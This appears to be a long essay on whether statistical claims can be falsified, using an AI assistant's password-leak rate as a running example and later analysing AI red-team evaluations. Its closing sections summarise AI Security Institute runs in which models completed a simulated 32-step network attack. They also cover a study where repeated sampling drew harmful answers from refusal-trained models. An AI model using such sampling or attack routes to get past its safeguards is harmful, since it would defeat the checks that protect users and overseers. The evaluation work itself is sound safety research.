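As runs accumulate, b becomes negligible next to the other terms, and the ratio approaches 1 + 99a/q. If the fault would produce such data about as readily as a true rate of 3% would, a and q are about equal and the limit is about 100. One run with 12 leaks then gives a ratio of 20 instead of 25, two runs give 86, three give 99, and a thousand give 100. If the odds start even, the probability of the 1% rate never falls below about 1%. If they start at 9 to 1 in its favor, it never falls below about 8%.

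The limit is higher if the fault would rarely produce this particular result. If the fault is a tenth as likely to produce it as a true rate of 3% is, the limit is about 1,000. In either case, the tester gains nothing by running more conversations through the same set-up, but she does gain by inspecting it or by repeating the test with a second set-up that shares no parts with the first.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

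In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass almost freely through rock, appeared to travel faster than light, which physicists found hard to believe. Its detector, in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, recorded neutrinos from a beam produced 730 km away at CERN, near Geneva. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported from about 16,000 events that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The statistical uncertainty was 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from known imperfections of the equipment was 7.4 nanoseconds, which together put the result 6.0 standard deviations from the speed of light. Chance alone would produce so large an excess about once in a billion experiments.

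The collaboration had been careful. Swiss and German metrology institutes had calibrated the link between the clocks at the two sites, and the physicists had analyzed the data before seeing the final timing corrections. They found no significant difference in arrival times between day and night or between seasons. That autumn they repeated the measurement with very short pulses of protons, so that they could match each neutrino to the pulse that produced it. In the 20 events they recorded, the neutrinos arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average, with an uncertainty of 3.7.

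This repetition ruled out one suspected error, in how the team had compared neutrino arrivals with the original beam's long proton pulses, but it used the same clocks. In 2012 the collaboration traced the early arrival to its timing equipment, where a badly connected optical fibre had delayed the GPS signal. The detector's clock therefore ran behind and stamped the arrivals too early. After the physicists corrected the timing, the neutrinos no longer appeared to be faster than light.

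Bayes' rule makes the initial disbelief look reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that a physicist had put the probability of neutrinos being this much faster than light at one in a million, and the probability of an unnoticed fault that would look the same at one in a hundred. Both explanations predict the result equally well, so the odds remain 10,000 to 1 for the fault. A significance of ten standard deviations would not have changed those odds, because it is evidence only against chance. The low prior was well founded because, as Adam and colleagues noted, neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had kept to the speed of light within 2 parts in a billion, while the new result was off by 25 parts in a million, although the supernova's neutrinos had much lower energies.

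To their credit, they kept looking for "possible still unknown systematic effects" and declined to offer any theoretical interpretation. The 7.4 nanoseconds covered a dozen imperfections they knew about, and no such list can include a fault nobody has thought of.

Less than a year later, CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson at about five standard deviations, and that result has stood. The statistician Tony O'Hagan, whom Sprenger quotes, complained that such a strict standard makes sense only if the particle was extremely improbable beforehand or a false announcement would be disastrous. OPERA had already shown a different weakness of the standard, since requiring more standard deviations does not protect against a bad connection.

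### The frequentist reply

Many statisticians refuse to calculate a residual probability. In classical, or frequentist, statistics, a probability describes how often something happens, or how strongly a process tends to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a hypothesis has no such tendency, because it is true or false once and for all. The claim that the assistant's leak rate is at most 1% is therefore either true or false. Anyone who gives it a probability of 4% is describing a belief, and Fisher dismissed such quantities as "mere psychological tendencies". The two testers in the example arrived at different probabilities, 4% and 26%, from the same log.

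The frequentist instead offers an error level, which holds whatever anyone believed beforehand, provided that the set-up is sound. A regulator who has to apply one rule to every developer may reasonably prefer this guarantee to an argument about priors.

Frequentists have no objection to a prior that is itself a frequency. Suppose a testing firm knows that of every 1,000 assistants it receives, 900 leak at 1% and 100 leak at 3%. The rule will reject the claim for about 28 of the 900 and 93 of the 100, so 28 of 121 rejections, or 23%, are mistaken. Frequentists and Bayesians both accept this figure. Sprenger reports an objection by the economist Aris Spanos, who argues that the prior in the HIV example is also a frequency. Spanos's reason is that a donor's infection is an event in a population, whereas a scientific hypothesis describes the mechanism that generates the data, and there is no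 population of mechanisms to draw it from.

Lindley replies that a probability always belongs to a person and depends on what that person knows, and that we should say "your" probability, never "the" probability. John Nelder, commenting on Lindley's paper, objected that a person can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong if the world is not as they assumed. This objection applies both to the 4%, which relies on the rate being either 1% or 3%, and to the frequentist's 5%, which relies on the conversations being independent and the counter working.

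Frequentists are right that a test cannot supply the residual probability. But a developer deciding whether to release the assistant still has to judge whether the claim is true, and that judgment depends on a prior even if nobody writes it down. Some statisticians, among them Richard Royall, propose reporting only the likelihood ratio, which is 25 for both testers, and letting each reader supply the prior odds. This works well for comparing 1% with 3%. Comparing "at most 1%" with "more than 1%", however, requires averaging the likelihoods of the rates in each range, and Sprenger points out that the weights in that average are themselves prior probabilities.

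## Proposals for counting an improbable result as a refutation

A developer who sees 60 leaks in 500 conversations will drop the claim that the assistant leaks at most 1% of the time, whatever she believed before. The probability of so many leaks at a rate of 1% is less than one in 10^43. She treats the claim as refuted, although the result does not logically contradict it. Since at least 1843, philosophers and statisticians have been trying to find a rule that justifies this.

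### Popper's methodological decision

Popper called the difficulty a "stumbling block", and said that it would be a touchstone for testing his own theory of science. In passages that Konstantin Genin quotes in his talk *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, Popper starts from what physicists do. A physicist can usually decide whether a probability hypothesis is "practically falsified", by which Popper means useless for making predictions. Since logic does not force this decision, the physicist needs a rule, and Popper's rule is to treat highly improbable events as ruled out. With the rule as a premise, the argument is valid:

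1. If the assistant leaks in at most 1% of conversations, 60 leaks in 500 are highly improbable.
2. Highly improbable events do not happen.
3. There were 60 leaks in 500 conversations.
4. Therefore the assistant leaks in more than 1% of conversations.

Popper offered premise 2 as a decision about how to do research, and a decision is neither true nor false. If premise 2 were a statement about the world, it would be false, because highly improbable events happen all the time.

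Popper himself asked what entitles us to rule these events out and where "high improbability" begins, but he was unwilling to name a value. A threshold of 5% would count up to one true hypothesis in twenty as refuted, while a threshold of 10^-100 would let the assistant with 60 leaks pass.

Popper had a better answer to the question of what justifies counting an improbable result as a refutation. Physicists try to explain effects that they can reproduce, and he proposed a rule that they never explain such effects as an accumulation of accidents. A huge accident may happen once, but nobody can reproduce it on demand. The rule excludes the claim that particles move at random and only seem to obey gravity.

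The position of the line also matters less as the sample grows. Suppose one scientist draws it at 5% and another at one in a million. With 500 conversations, the first scientist rejects the 1% claim at 10 or more leaks and the second at 20 or more, so they disagree about observed rates from 2% to just under 4%. With 50,000 conversations, they reject it at 538 leaks and about 610, and disagree only about observed rates between roughly 1.08% and 1.22%. They still have to choose a line, but few results will fall between their two choices.

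### Cournot's principle

The French mathematician and economist Antoine Augustin Cournot had made a bolder proposal in 1843, that an event with a vanishingly small probability is physically impossible. His example was a heavy cone balancing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but which nobody expects to see. The mathematician Émile Borel later called a version of this principle the only law of chance. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms in 1933, also stated a version, that we can be practically certain a very improbable event will not happen in a single trial.

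They had a good reason to want such a principle, because we can't predict anything from the mathematics of probability alone. Even the law of large numbers, applied to a finite run, implies only that a large gap between the observed proportion and the true rate is improbable. To conclude that we won't see such a gap, we need something like Cournot's principle.

Lotteries seem to refute the principle that a sufficiently improbable event will not happen. If ten million people each hold a ticket, each has a one in ten million chance of winning, yet one of them wins. The usual reply is that the principle covers only an event that someone has singled out in advance, which is why a tester has to choose her rejection region before she sees the data. But every ticket holder can single out their own ticket in advance and predict that it will lose, and one of these predictions will be wrong.

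So the threshold has to depend on how many predictions people are making. Borel accepted this and proposed several thresholds. An individual could neglect a probability of one in a million, which he thought was about a Parisian's chance of dying in a traffic accident on a given day. For events anywhere on earth he suggested 10^-15, and for the cosmos 10^-50. These numbers are sensible, but they are conventions, so Cournot's principle does not avoid Popper's question about where to set the threshold.

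### Gillies's rule and Neyman's paradox

Any such rule also has to specify which improbable results count against the hypothesis. Fisher's disjunction, that either a rare chance has occurred or the theory is false, does not specify this. If we toss a fair coin a million times, the probability of exactly 500,000 heads is only 0.08%, but nobody would think that result refutes the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

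The philosopher Donald Gillies proposed a falsifying rule in 1971 that deals with this case. Roughly, a result falsifies a hypothesis if it falls in a region that has a low total probability under the hypothesis, and if every result in that region is much less probable than the most probable result overall. Exactly 500,000 heads fails the second condition because it is the most probable result. In practice, Gillies's rule rejects a hypothesis when the result lies far in the tails of the distribution, as Fisher's tests do.

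Gillies needed the second condition because more than one region can have a low total probability. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the probability of exactly 500 heads is 2.5%. A tester who rejects fairness if and only if she sees exactly 500 heads will therefore reject a fair coin in 2.5% of tests, so her absurd test is valid at the 5% level.

Neyman had found a harder case, in which the second condition doesn't help. Suppose an instrument's errors are normally distributed with unknown spread, and our hypothesis is that their average is zero. We measure two errors. The standard test, Student's t-test, amounts to dividing the sum of the two errors by their difference, ignoring signs, and rejecting the hypothesis if the ratio is large. But if the average is zero, the sum and the difference are independent and have the same distribution, so dividing the difference by the sum would give a ratio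 with the same distribution as the original.

| The two errors | Sum ÷ difference | p-value | Difference ÷ sum | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1 and 9.9 | 100 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 99.4% |
| 10 and −9.8 | 0.01 | 99.4% | 99 | 0.6% |

A test based on the first ratio sensibly rejects an average of zero when both errors are close to 10, but a test based on the second rejects it when the errors lie on opposite sides of zero, which is silly. Both ratios have the same improbable tails under the hypothesis, so Gillies's rule gives no reason to prefer one to the other, a problem known as Neyman's paradox. Neyman also proved that, unless every measured error is exactly zero, someone who has seen the data can construct a ratio that has the same distribution under the hypothesis but is infinite for those data, and can therefore always reject the hypothesis.

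### Neyman and Pearson, Redhead and Albert

Neyman and Pearson proposed choosing the rejection region by its power. If a coin lands heads 55% of the time, a test that rejects fairness at exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses detects the bias only about 0.02% of the time, which is less often than it rejects a fair coin. The usual test rejects fairness at 468 heads or fewer and at 532 or more. It wrongly rejects a fair coin about 4.6% of the time and detects the 55% coin about 88% of the time.

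However, usually no region is best against every rival. A tester who worries only about too many heads can reject at 527 or more, which raises her power against the 55% coin to about 93%. But then she has almost no chance of detecting a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. In *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses*, the paper behind his talk, Genin concludes that the choice of region always favors some alternatives over others. He also reports Gillies's complaint that Neyman and Pearson restrict the set of alternatives artificially.

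Neyman had a partial reply. We can require that a test reject a hypothesis at least as often when it is false as when it is true. Statisticians call such a test unbiased. The one-sided test for too many heads fails this requirement. Among the tests that meet it at the 4.6% level, the usual two-sided test has the greatest power against every possible bias in the coin. The requirement is reasonable, but it is another choice we make, and we cannot derive it from the hypothesis that the coin is fair. I see no way to remove the alternatives from the problem, and given the two ratios, I don't think we should want to.

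The philosopher Michael Redhead strengthened the paradox in 1974 by describing rules that disagree about every sample. For continuous measurements, even a change of units can change whether a result falsifies a model. Suppose a model says that a response time is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 seconds. Measured in seconds, all these times have the same probability density, so there is no tail. Measured in responses per second, very high speeds have a very low probability density. A response faster than a tenth of a second, which has a probability of 1%, now lies in the tail and falsifies the model.

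The economist Max Albert replied that real instruments do not record continuous values. A clock that rounds to the nearest millisecond has finitely many readings, and a reading has the same probability under the model whether we call it 0.05 seconds or 20 responses per second. Genin does not adopt this solution because scientists routinely formulate their problems with continuous variables, but he requires that a test's verdict depend only on rounded data. Albert's solution removes the dependence on units, but it gives no reason to prefer one of Neyman's two ratios, since we can calculate both from rounded readings.

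### Mayo's severe tests

Power describes a test before the data arrive. The philosopher Deborah Mayo uses the same kind of probability afterwards, to judge what a particular result supports. As Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, define it, a hypothesis passes a severe test with some data if it meets two conditions:

- The data agree with the hypothesis.
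- If the hypothesis were false, the test would very probably have produced data that agree with it less well.

Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. If students who haven't mastered the material almost never score that high, her score is good evidence that she has mastered it. A strict follower of Neyman would say we may trust the score because a policy of trusting such scores rarely goes wrong, but Mayo and Spanos want a reason that concerns this particular student.

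In the leak test, suppose the tester sees 12 leaks in 500 conversations and wants to infer that the leak rate is above some value. Fewer than 12 leaks would fit this claim less well, so the claim's severity is the probability of fewer than 12 leaks if the rate were exactly that value, the worst case in which the claim is false.

| Claim inferred from 12 leaks | Severity |
|---|---|
| The rate is above 1% | 99.5% |
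| The rate is above 1.5% | 92% |
| The rate is above 2% | 70% |
| The rate is above 3% | 18% |

The log is good evidence for a rate above 1% and poor evidence for a rate above 3%. If there had been only 10 leaks, the severity of the claim that the rate is above 2% would have been 46% instead of 70%, although the verdict under the ten-leak rule would be the same. Mayo and Spanos consider this sensitivity to the actual result an advantage over reporting only a rejection.

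Mayo and Spanos say that severity measures how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. For the blood donor who tests positive for HIV, the claim that he is infected passes with a severity of 99%, but its probability is only about 1%. Their position is consistent, but a doctor deciding what to tell the donor needs the probability.

Mayo took the idea of severe tests from Popper, who held that a hypothesis that survives them may be true, but denied that its survival gives us a reason to rely on it. Mayo and Spanos think survival does give us a reason, if the test was unlikely to pass a false hypothesis. They can therefore treat a rejection as evidence for the opposite claim, as in the table.

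Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, argues that the two notions are too different for Mayo's to count as Popper's. Popper measured severity with the ratio

p(e, hb) / p(e, b)

Severity is the probability of the evidence e given the hypothesis h and background knowledge b, divided by the probability of e given b alone. If a hypothesis makes an event certain and background knowledge gives it a 1% chance, the severity is 100. The ratio depends only on statements that anyone can inspect.

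Mayo's severity also depends on tests that the researcher ran but did not report. Suppose he runs three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the significant one. If all three hypotheses were true, the chance of at least one rejection would be 14%, so in Rubin's account of Mayo's view the minimum severity falls from 95% to 86%. Popper's ratio stays the same. Rubin adds that if a researcher may change the analysis in response to the data, nobody can count the analyses he would have run on other samples, so the loss of severity is unknown.

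Rubin is right about the history, and his last point is a practical problem for Mayo. But I don't think ignoring unreported tests is a virtue of Popper's ratio. If two other tests came out negative, that is relevant to how seriously a reader should take the third. Popper's ratio can't reflect those tests, so other scientists have to find out about them. Rubin accepts this because, for Popper, objectivity comes from scientists criticizing one another, not from a formula.

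Genin raises a different objection, to equating "falsifiable" with "severely testable". The hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair cannot pass a severe test, because whatever the tosses show, a coin with a tiny bias could have produced results that fit fairness equally well. Yet Genin regards "the coin is fair" as a model case of a falsifiable hypothesis. This is a good reason to distinguish the two notions, but it does little to undermine severity, because Mayo can agree that exact fairness never passes a severe test and infer only that any bias is smaller than some stated amount.

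### Gelman and Shalizi against Briggs

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi think that rejecting a model is already close to Popperian refutation. In a 2013 paper that Genin quotes, they write that other probabilistic statements follow deductively from a statistical model's probabilistic assumptions. Researchers work out these consequences by simulation and then check whether the real data conform to them.

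For example, the tester could simulate 10,000 logs of 500 independent conversations with a leak rate of 1%. About 50 of these logs would contain 12 or more leaks. She could also check how closely the leaks cluster. If all 12 real leaks occurred within 20 consecutive conversations and no simulated log has such a tight cluster, she should doubt the assumption of independence, perhaps more than the 1% rate.

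Gelman and Shalizi say that they could apply modus tollens if the data strictly violated the model's implications, but that they have only "evidence and probabilities". They then place model checking in the tradition that runs through Popper. Their description is accurate, including the concession that they have only probabilities, since repeating the simulation a million times would only measure the improbability of the data more precisely.

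*A new cure for insomnia*, on the website of the statistician William Briggs, takes the opposite view. It argues that "falsified" means only that something has turned out to be certainly false. It concludes that falsifiability is useless with statistical arguments, because nobody can falsify a probability statement in this sense, and that such statements are metaphysical by Popper's standard. It also calls falsifiability useless for true theories, because nobody can falsify those either.

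The second complaint confuses being falsifiable with being false. "The assistant never reveals the password" may be true, but it is falsifiable because we can describe an observation that would contradict it. The first complaint is correct about the word "falsified", but that does not justify the word "useless". A leak rate of at most 1% makes some logs far more probable than others, and a tester can design an experiment that will almost certainly lead us to reject the claim if the true rate is 3%. Such an experiment provides much of what Popper wanted from falsifiability, although its result would not strictly contradict the claim.

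### Which statistical hypotheses are falsifiable?

Redhead remarked that Popper demanded refutability in science, not refutation. Genin starts from this remark and asks which hypotheses are *falsifiable*, rather than when data have falsified a hypothesis.

Genin's model cases are hypotheses like "all ravens are black" and "this computer program will never halt". To test either one, we suspend judgment until we see a raven of another color or the program halts, and then conclude that the hypothesis is false. This method never reaches a false conclusion, never has to retract a conclusion, and eventually concludes that the hypothesis is false if and only if it is false. Genin grants that the last property requires assuming that a non-black raven, if there is one, will eventually turn up. He then weakens the three properties just enough that tests on random samples can have them.

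- **F1.** A hypothesis is falsifiable if there is a method that never errs, never retracts a conclusion, and in the limit concludes that the hypothesis is false exactly when it is false.
- **F2.** A hypothesis is falsifiable if, for every error level α above zero, there is a method whose chance of a false conclusion is at most α at every sample size, and whose chance of concluding that the hypothesis is false approaches 1 exactly when it is false.
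- **F3.** This is the same as F2, except that the method's chance of correctly rejecting the hypothesis must also never fall by more than α as the sample grows.

F1 fits universal claims, but a claim about a rate between 0 and 1 cannot meet it. F1 requires a single method that is free of error, while F2 allows a different method for each error level and doesn't require any of them to reduce the risk of error to zero. In all three definitions, failing to reject a hypothesis means suspending judgment, not accepting it.

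The claim that an assistant leaks in at most 1% of conversations is falsifiable in the F2 sense. Genin's proof uses a rule that rejects such a claim when the observed proportion of leaks after n conversations is at least 1% plus a margin

t = √( ln(π²n² / 6α) / 2n )

For α = 5%, the rule rejects the claim only if the observed rate is at least about 13.6% after 500 conversations, 1.39% after a million or 1.045% after 100 million. These thresholds are extremely conservative, but their margin above 1% shrinks toward zero as the sample grows. If the true rate is above 1% by any amount, the rule will therefore almost certainly reject the claim once the sample is large enough. If the claim is true, the chances of a false rejection at each sample size add up to at most 5%.

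F2 also excludes the absurd test from Neyman's paradox, which rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair when exactly half the tosses are heads. If the coin is biased, the probability of that result shrinks toward zero as the number of tosses grows, so the test will never reliably detect the bias.

F3 also requires that collecting more data not seriously reduce the chance of a correct rejection. Many textbook tests fail this requirement, and so does the leak test. With 470 conversations, a tester working at the 5% level can reject the 1% claim if she sees at least 9 leaks, and she has a 60% chance of doing so if the true rate is 2%. With 500 conversations she needs at least 10 leaks, and her chance falls to 54%. The extra conversations make a correct rejection less likely because the threshold can only rise by whole leaks.

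Genin points out that in medicine this defect may even be immoral, since a larger trial would expose more patients to side effects and be less likely to detect a real benefit. A test usually can't improve with every additional observation if its chance of a false rejection must also approach zero, but we can keep any loss below α. Genin's proof does this partly by ignoring the extra observations at a bad sample size. If 500 conversations were a bad sample size, for example, a tester would apply the test to only the first 470.

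### Genin's theorem and the biased coin

Genin proves that, under weak assumptions, exactly the same hypotheses meet F2 and F3, even though F3 is stricter. They are the closed sets in the weak topology on probability distributions.

A topology defines what it means for a sequence to approach a limit. In the weak topology, a sequence of distributions approaches a distribution P if the probability of each event approaches its probability under P. The definition leaves out events whose boundary has a positive probability under P, because no measurement of finite precision could reliably decide whether they occurred. A hypothesis is a set of distributions, and it is closed if no sequence in the set approaches a distribution outside it.

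For a coin, a single number between 0 and 1, the probability of heads, fixes the distribution. "The coin is fair" is the set that contains only 0.5. A sequence in this set can only approach 0.5, so the set is closed and the hypothesis is falsifiable. "The coin is biased" is the set of all the other numbers from 0 to 1. The sequence 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on stays in this set but approaches 0.5, which is outside it, so the set is not closed and the hypothesis is not falsifiable.

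We can also show this without topology. Suppose a test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting "the coin is biased" whenever the coin is biased. For a fixed number of tosses, the probability of rejection changes continuously with the probability of heads. If it is at most 5% at 0.501, 0.5001 and every other value near 0.5, it must also be at most 5% at 0.5. The test therefore has at most a 5% chance of rejecting "the coin is biased" even when the coin is fair, however many tosses it uses. A test of "the coin is fair" does not have this problem, because it has to keep the probability of rejection low only at 0.5 and can let it rise on either side.

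We can reject fairness, and so establish bias, at any error level we choose, but we cannot establish exact fairness. This asymmetry resembles the one between universal and existential claims.

The theorem partly answers Popper's question about where to draw the line. If a hypothesis is falsifiable at one error level between 0 and 1, it is falsifiable at every such level. If one scientist sets the level at 5% and another at one in a million, they may disagree about whether a given log counts as a refutation, but they must agree about which hypotheses are falsifiable.

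The hypotheses Genin calls falsifiable are still what Neyman and Pearson would call rejectable. The tester can make the chance of error as small as she likes and, with enough data, bring the power against any particular alternative as close to 100% as she likes. But any rejection may be mistaken, and the definition doesn't limit how much data she will need. The classification can also separate claims that nobody would distinguish in practice. For example, it separates "at most 1%" from "less than 1%", which, unlike the first, is not a closed set because rates below 1% can approach 1%.

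Genin considers many causal hypotheses respectable even though they are neither falsifiable nor verifiable in his sense, so he does not use his criterion to decide whether a hypothesis is scientific. The biased coin shows how we can still investigate such a hypothesis. "The bias is at least 1 percentage point" is falsifiable, and so are "at least 0.1 points", "at least 0.01 points", and so on. "The coin is biased" means that at least one claim in this endless list is true. A method can therefore converge on the right answer to whether the coin is fair or biased, but no finite sample guarantees a limit on both kinds of error.

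### Testing by betting

If a test has a 5% error level at a fixed sample size, that level no longer holds when a tester checks the result after every conversation and stops as soon as it is significant. If she is willing to go on long enough, she will almost certainly reject the hypothesis that the rate is 1%, even when it is exactly 1%. Testing by betting avoids this problem. The idea goes back to the French mathematician Jean Ville in 1939, and Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk have done much to develop it.

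The tester could start with $1 and bet against the developer's claim. Before each conversation, she divides her money between "leak" and "no leak", at odds that would be fair if the leak rate were exactly 1%. A winning bet returns 100 times the stake if it was on "leak" and 1/0.99 times the stake if it was on "no leak".

Suppose she suspects a rate of 3%, so she always puts 3% of her money on a leak and 97% on no leak. Each leak multiplies her money by 0.03 × 100 = 3. Each clean conversation multiplies it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is

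0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1

She therefore neither gains nor loses on average. If the true rate is below 1%, she loses on average. Her money at any point is an *e-value*, a quantity that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

She rejects the claim when she has multiplied her stake by 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. Ville proved that if the claim is true, the probability that she *ever* reaches this amount is at most α. Suppose she starts with $1 and stops as soon as she has $20. If she had more than a 1 in 20 chance of getting there, she would end with more than $1 on average, which is impossible when no bet is better than fair. She may therefore look at the log as often as she likes, stop early, or add another 200 conversations because the result looks promising, and the error level still holds.

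After 12 leaks in 500 conversations she has about $25, so she rejects the claim. Her bets are set up so that her money in dollars equals the likelihood ratio for 3% against 1%. After 10 leaks she would have only $2.70.

Being free to stop at any time reduces the test's power somewhat. After 500 conversations, the bettor needs 12 leaks to have $20, while the fixed test needs 10. If the true rate is 3%, the fixed test detects it 93% of the time, and a bettor who looks only at the end detects it 82% of the time. A bettor who watches throughout detects it somewhat more often, and if she continues until she has $20, she needs about 260 conversations on average.

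The tester can also bet badly. If the true rate is 1.5%, the developer's claim is false, but she will eventually lose nearly all her money if she bets as if the rate were 3%. She can reduce this risk by dividing her dollar among several strategies, one for each rate she takes seriously. The total is still an e-value. But two testers who both follow the rules can get different verdicts from the same log if they divide their money differently.

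Betting does not remove Neyman's paradox either. A tester could bet all her money on exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a coin, at the odds that fairness implies. If she won, she would have almost 40 times her stake and would reject fairness. But betting requires her to choose an outcome in advance, and only someone who thought that the coin somehow favored exactly 500 heads would choose that one. Her bet therefore shows which alternative she has in mind, as Neyman said a choice of test always does.

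Shafer and Vovk connect this approach to Cournot. In their version of his principle, a bettor who announces her bets in advance will not multiply her money by a large factor if the odds come from a true hypothesis. "Will not" here means "very probably will not", so a tester who rejects a hypothesis once she has turned $1 into $20 accepts a chance of up to one in twenty of rejecting a true hypothesis.

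## Which claims about an AI system can be refuted, proved or only rejected

Developers and testers mostly make five kinds of claim about an AI model. These can sound alike, but a single case of the behavior X affects them differently, as does a long search that finds none.

| Claim | One verified instance of X | Many attempts without an instance |
|---|---|---|
| "The model never does X" | Refutes it | Support it but cannot prove it |
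| "The model can do X" | Proves it | Cannot refute it |
| "The model cannot do X under any elicitation" | Refutes it | Cannot prove it and often barely support it |
| "The model does X at a rate below r" | Cannot contradict it, but may be enough to reject it if r is tiny | If there are enough of them, lead a tester to reject every rate of r or more |
| "The model does X less often than model B" | Settles nothing | Settle nothing until B takes the same test |

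The first two rows are the universal and existential claims from the password example. Elicitation, in the third row, means the prompts, tools and effort that people use to make a model show a behavior. "Never does X" covers the uses that the model actually gets, and a tester can sample from those. "Cannot do X under any elicitation" is stronger, since it also covers tricks that nobody has invented yet and testers therefore can't sample.

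Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much more a success changes the odds that a model has such an ability than a failure does. If a testing procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies those odds by 1/ε, which is 100 if ε is 1%. A failure to find the ability barely changes the odds, because a model that has it would probably also fail to show it on ordinary prompts.

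This last step depends on how good the testers are, and Kaur's formula gives more weight to failed campaigns by skilled red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave). If a team would succeed in 90% of its campaigns against a high-risk model and in 10% against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by 9. But a team can estimate that 90% only from models it has already broken, so it has no basis for an estimate when the ability is one that nobody has ever elicited.

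In the fourth row, the effect of one instance depends on r. If the developer claims a rate below one in a million, a single instance in 500 conversations has a p-value of about 0.05%, and most testers would reject the claim. If she claims a rate below 1%, one instance in 500 is fewer than the five expected at a rate of 1%.

The last two claims are also incomplete. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the elicitation, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker and how the testers sample, as well as the model. Model A may do X less often than model B on one set of prompts and more often on another, so the claim has to specify the prompts.

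### The 32-step network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists what this takes, including reconnaissance, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse engineering. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

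In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished the range in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

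These runs prove that all three models can finish this range. One success by each model would have been enough, with no need for an error level. The range has 32 dependent steps, so a model can't finish it by luck the way a student can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question.

However, the runs only prove what the model can do on this range, which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it cannot be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

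We learn much less from the runs about how often the models succeed. If the ten runs are independent and each has the same chance of success, the exact 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs goes from about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would have a probability of about 2.5% if the success rate were 7%, and so would three or fewer if it were 65%. A tester can therefore reject a success rate of 5% or less, and one of 70% or more, each with a p-value of about 1%. She cannot reject a rate of 10% or a rate of 50%, and the difference between them would matter to an attacker or a defender.

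The runs also don't show that the later checkpoint succeeds more often than the earlier one. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two small counts, gives a p-value of about 37%. This means that if both checkpoints had the same success rate, chance alone would divide the 9 successes in the 20 runs at least as unevenly as 6 and 3 about 37% of the time. If the proportions stayed the same, AISI would need about 30 runs of each checkpoint to get a clear result. The split would then be 18 successes against 9, with a p-value of 3.7%.

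AISI has other evidence that the later checkpoint is stronger. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. This proves that the later checkpoint can complete the range, but it is weak evidence that the two checkpoints differ. Even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all 10 of 10 attempts, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 21%.

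"Cooling Tower" also shows why it's risky to turn a failure into a "cannot". Strictly, the later success does not refute anything about the earlier checkpoint, because the two have different weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model). But someone who concluded in April that "Mythos Preview can't do this" would have been wrong about a model of that name within weeks. AISI did not draw that conclusion. It noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the failure said little about its skill with industrial equipment. On the ranges in general, performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

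### Why "never outputs X" is usually a claim about a rate

A language model writes its response one token at a time. For each position it computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. A power of e is always positive, so every token gets a positive probability, however low its score. A program that samples from these probabilities will therefore sometimes pick a token other than the most probable one, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

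*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that a model with a softmax gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. The softmax gives each token a positive probability given the tokens before it, and the probability of a whole response is the product of these probabilities.

Suppose the password is five tokens long and the assistant gives each token a probability of one in ten thousand. The probability that its response begins with the password is then 10^-20. At two billion prompts a day, the expected wait to see it is more than 100 million years. The risk is negligible, but the claim that the assistant *cannot* output the password is still false. For the same reason, "the model can output X" is true of every string X that fits within its length limit, however improbable.

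Under plain sampling, a model can output any string, so we know without a test that "cannot output this string" is false. A developer who says "never" must mean that X is too rare for anyone to see while the product is in use, which is a statistical hypothesis. The leak in conversation 212 refutes the literal "never", but it can only lead a tester to reject this hypothesis, because a leak would still be possible if the hypothesis were true. At a true rate of one in a trillion, the probability of at least one leak in 500 conversations would be about 5 in 10 billion.

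Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a claim that a model "never" does something can depend on the number of tries. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark to five models trained to refuse such requests, without using any tricks to get around that training. They first collected one response to each request with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and then sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1. The table gives the share of requests that got at least one harmful response.

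| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
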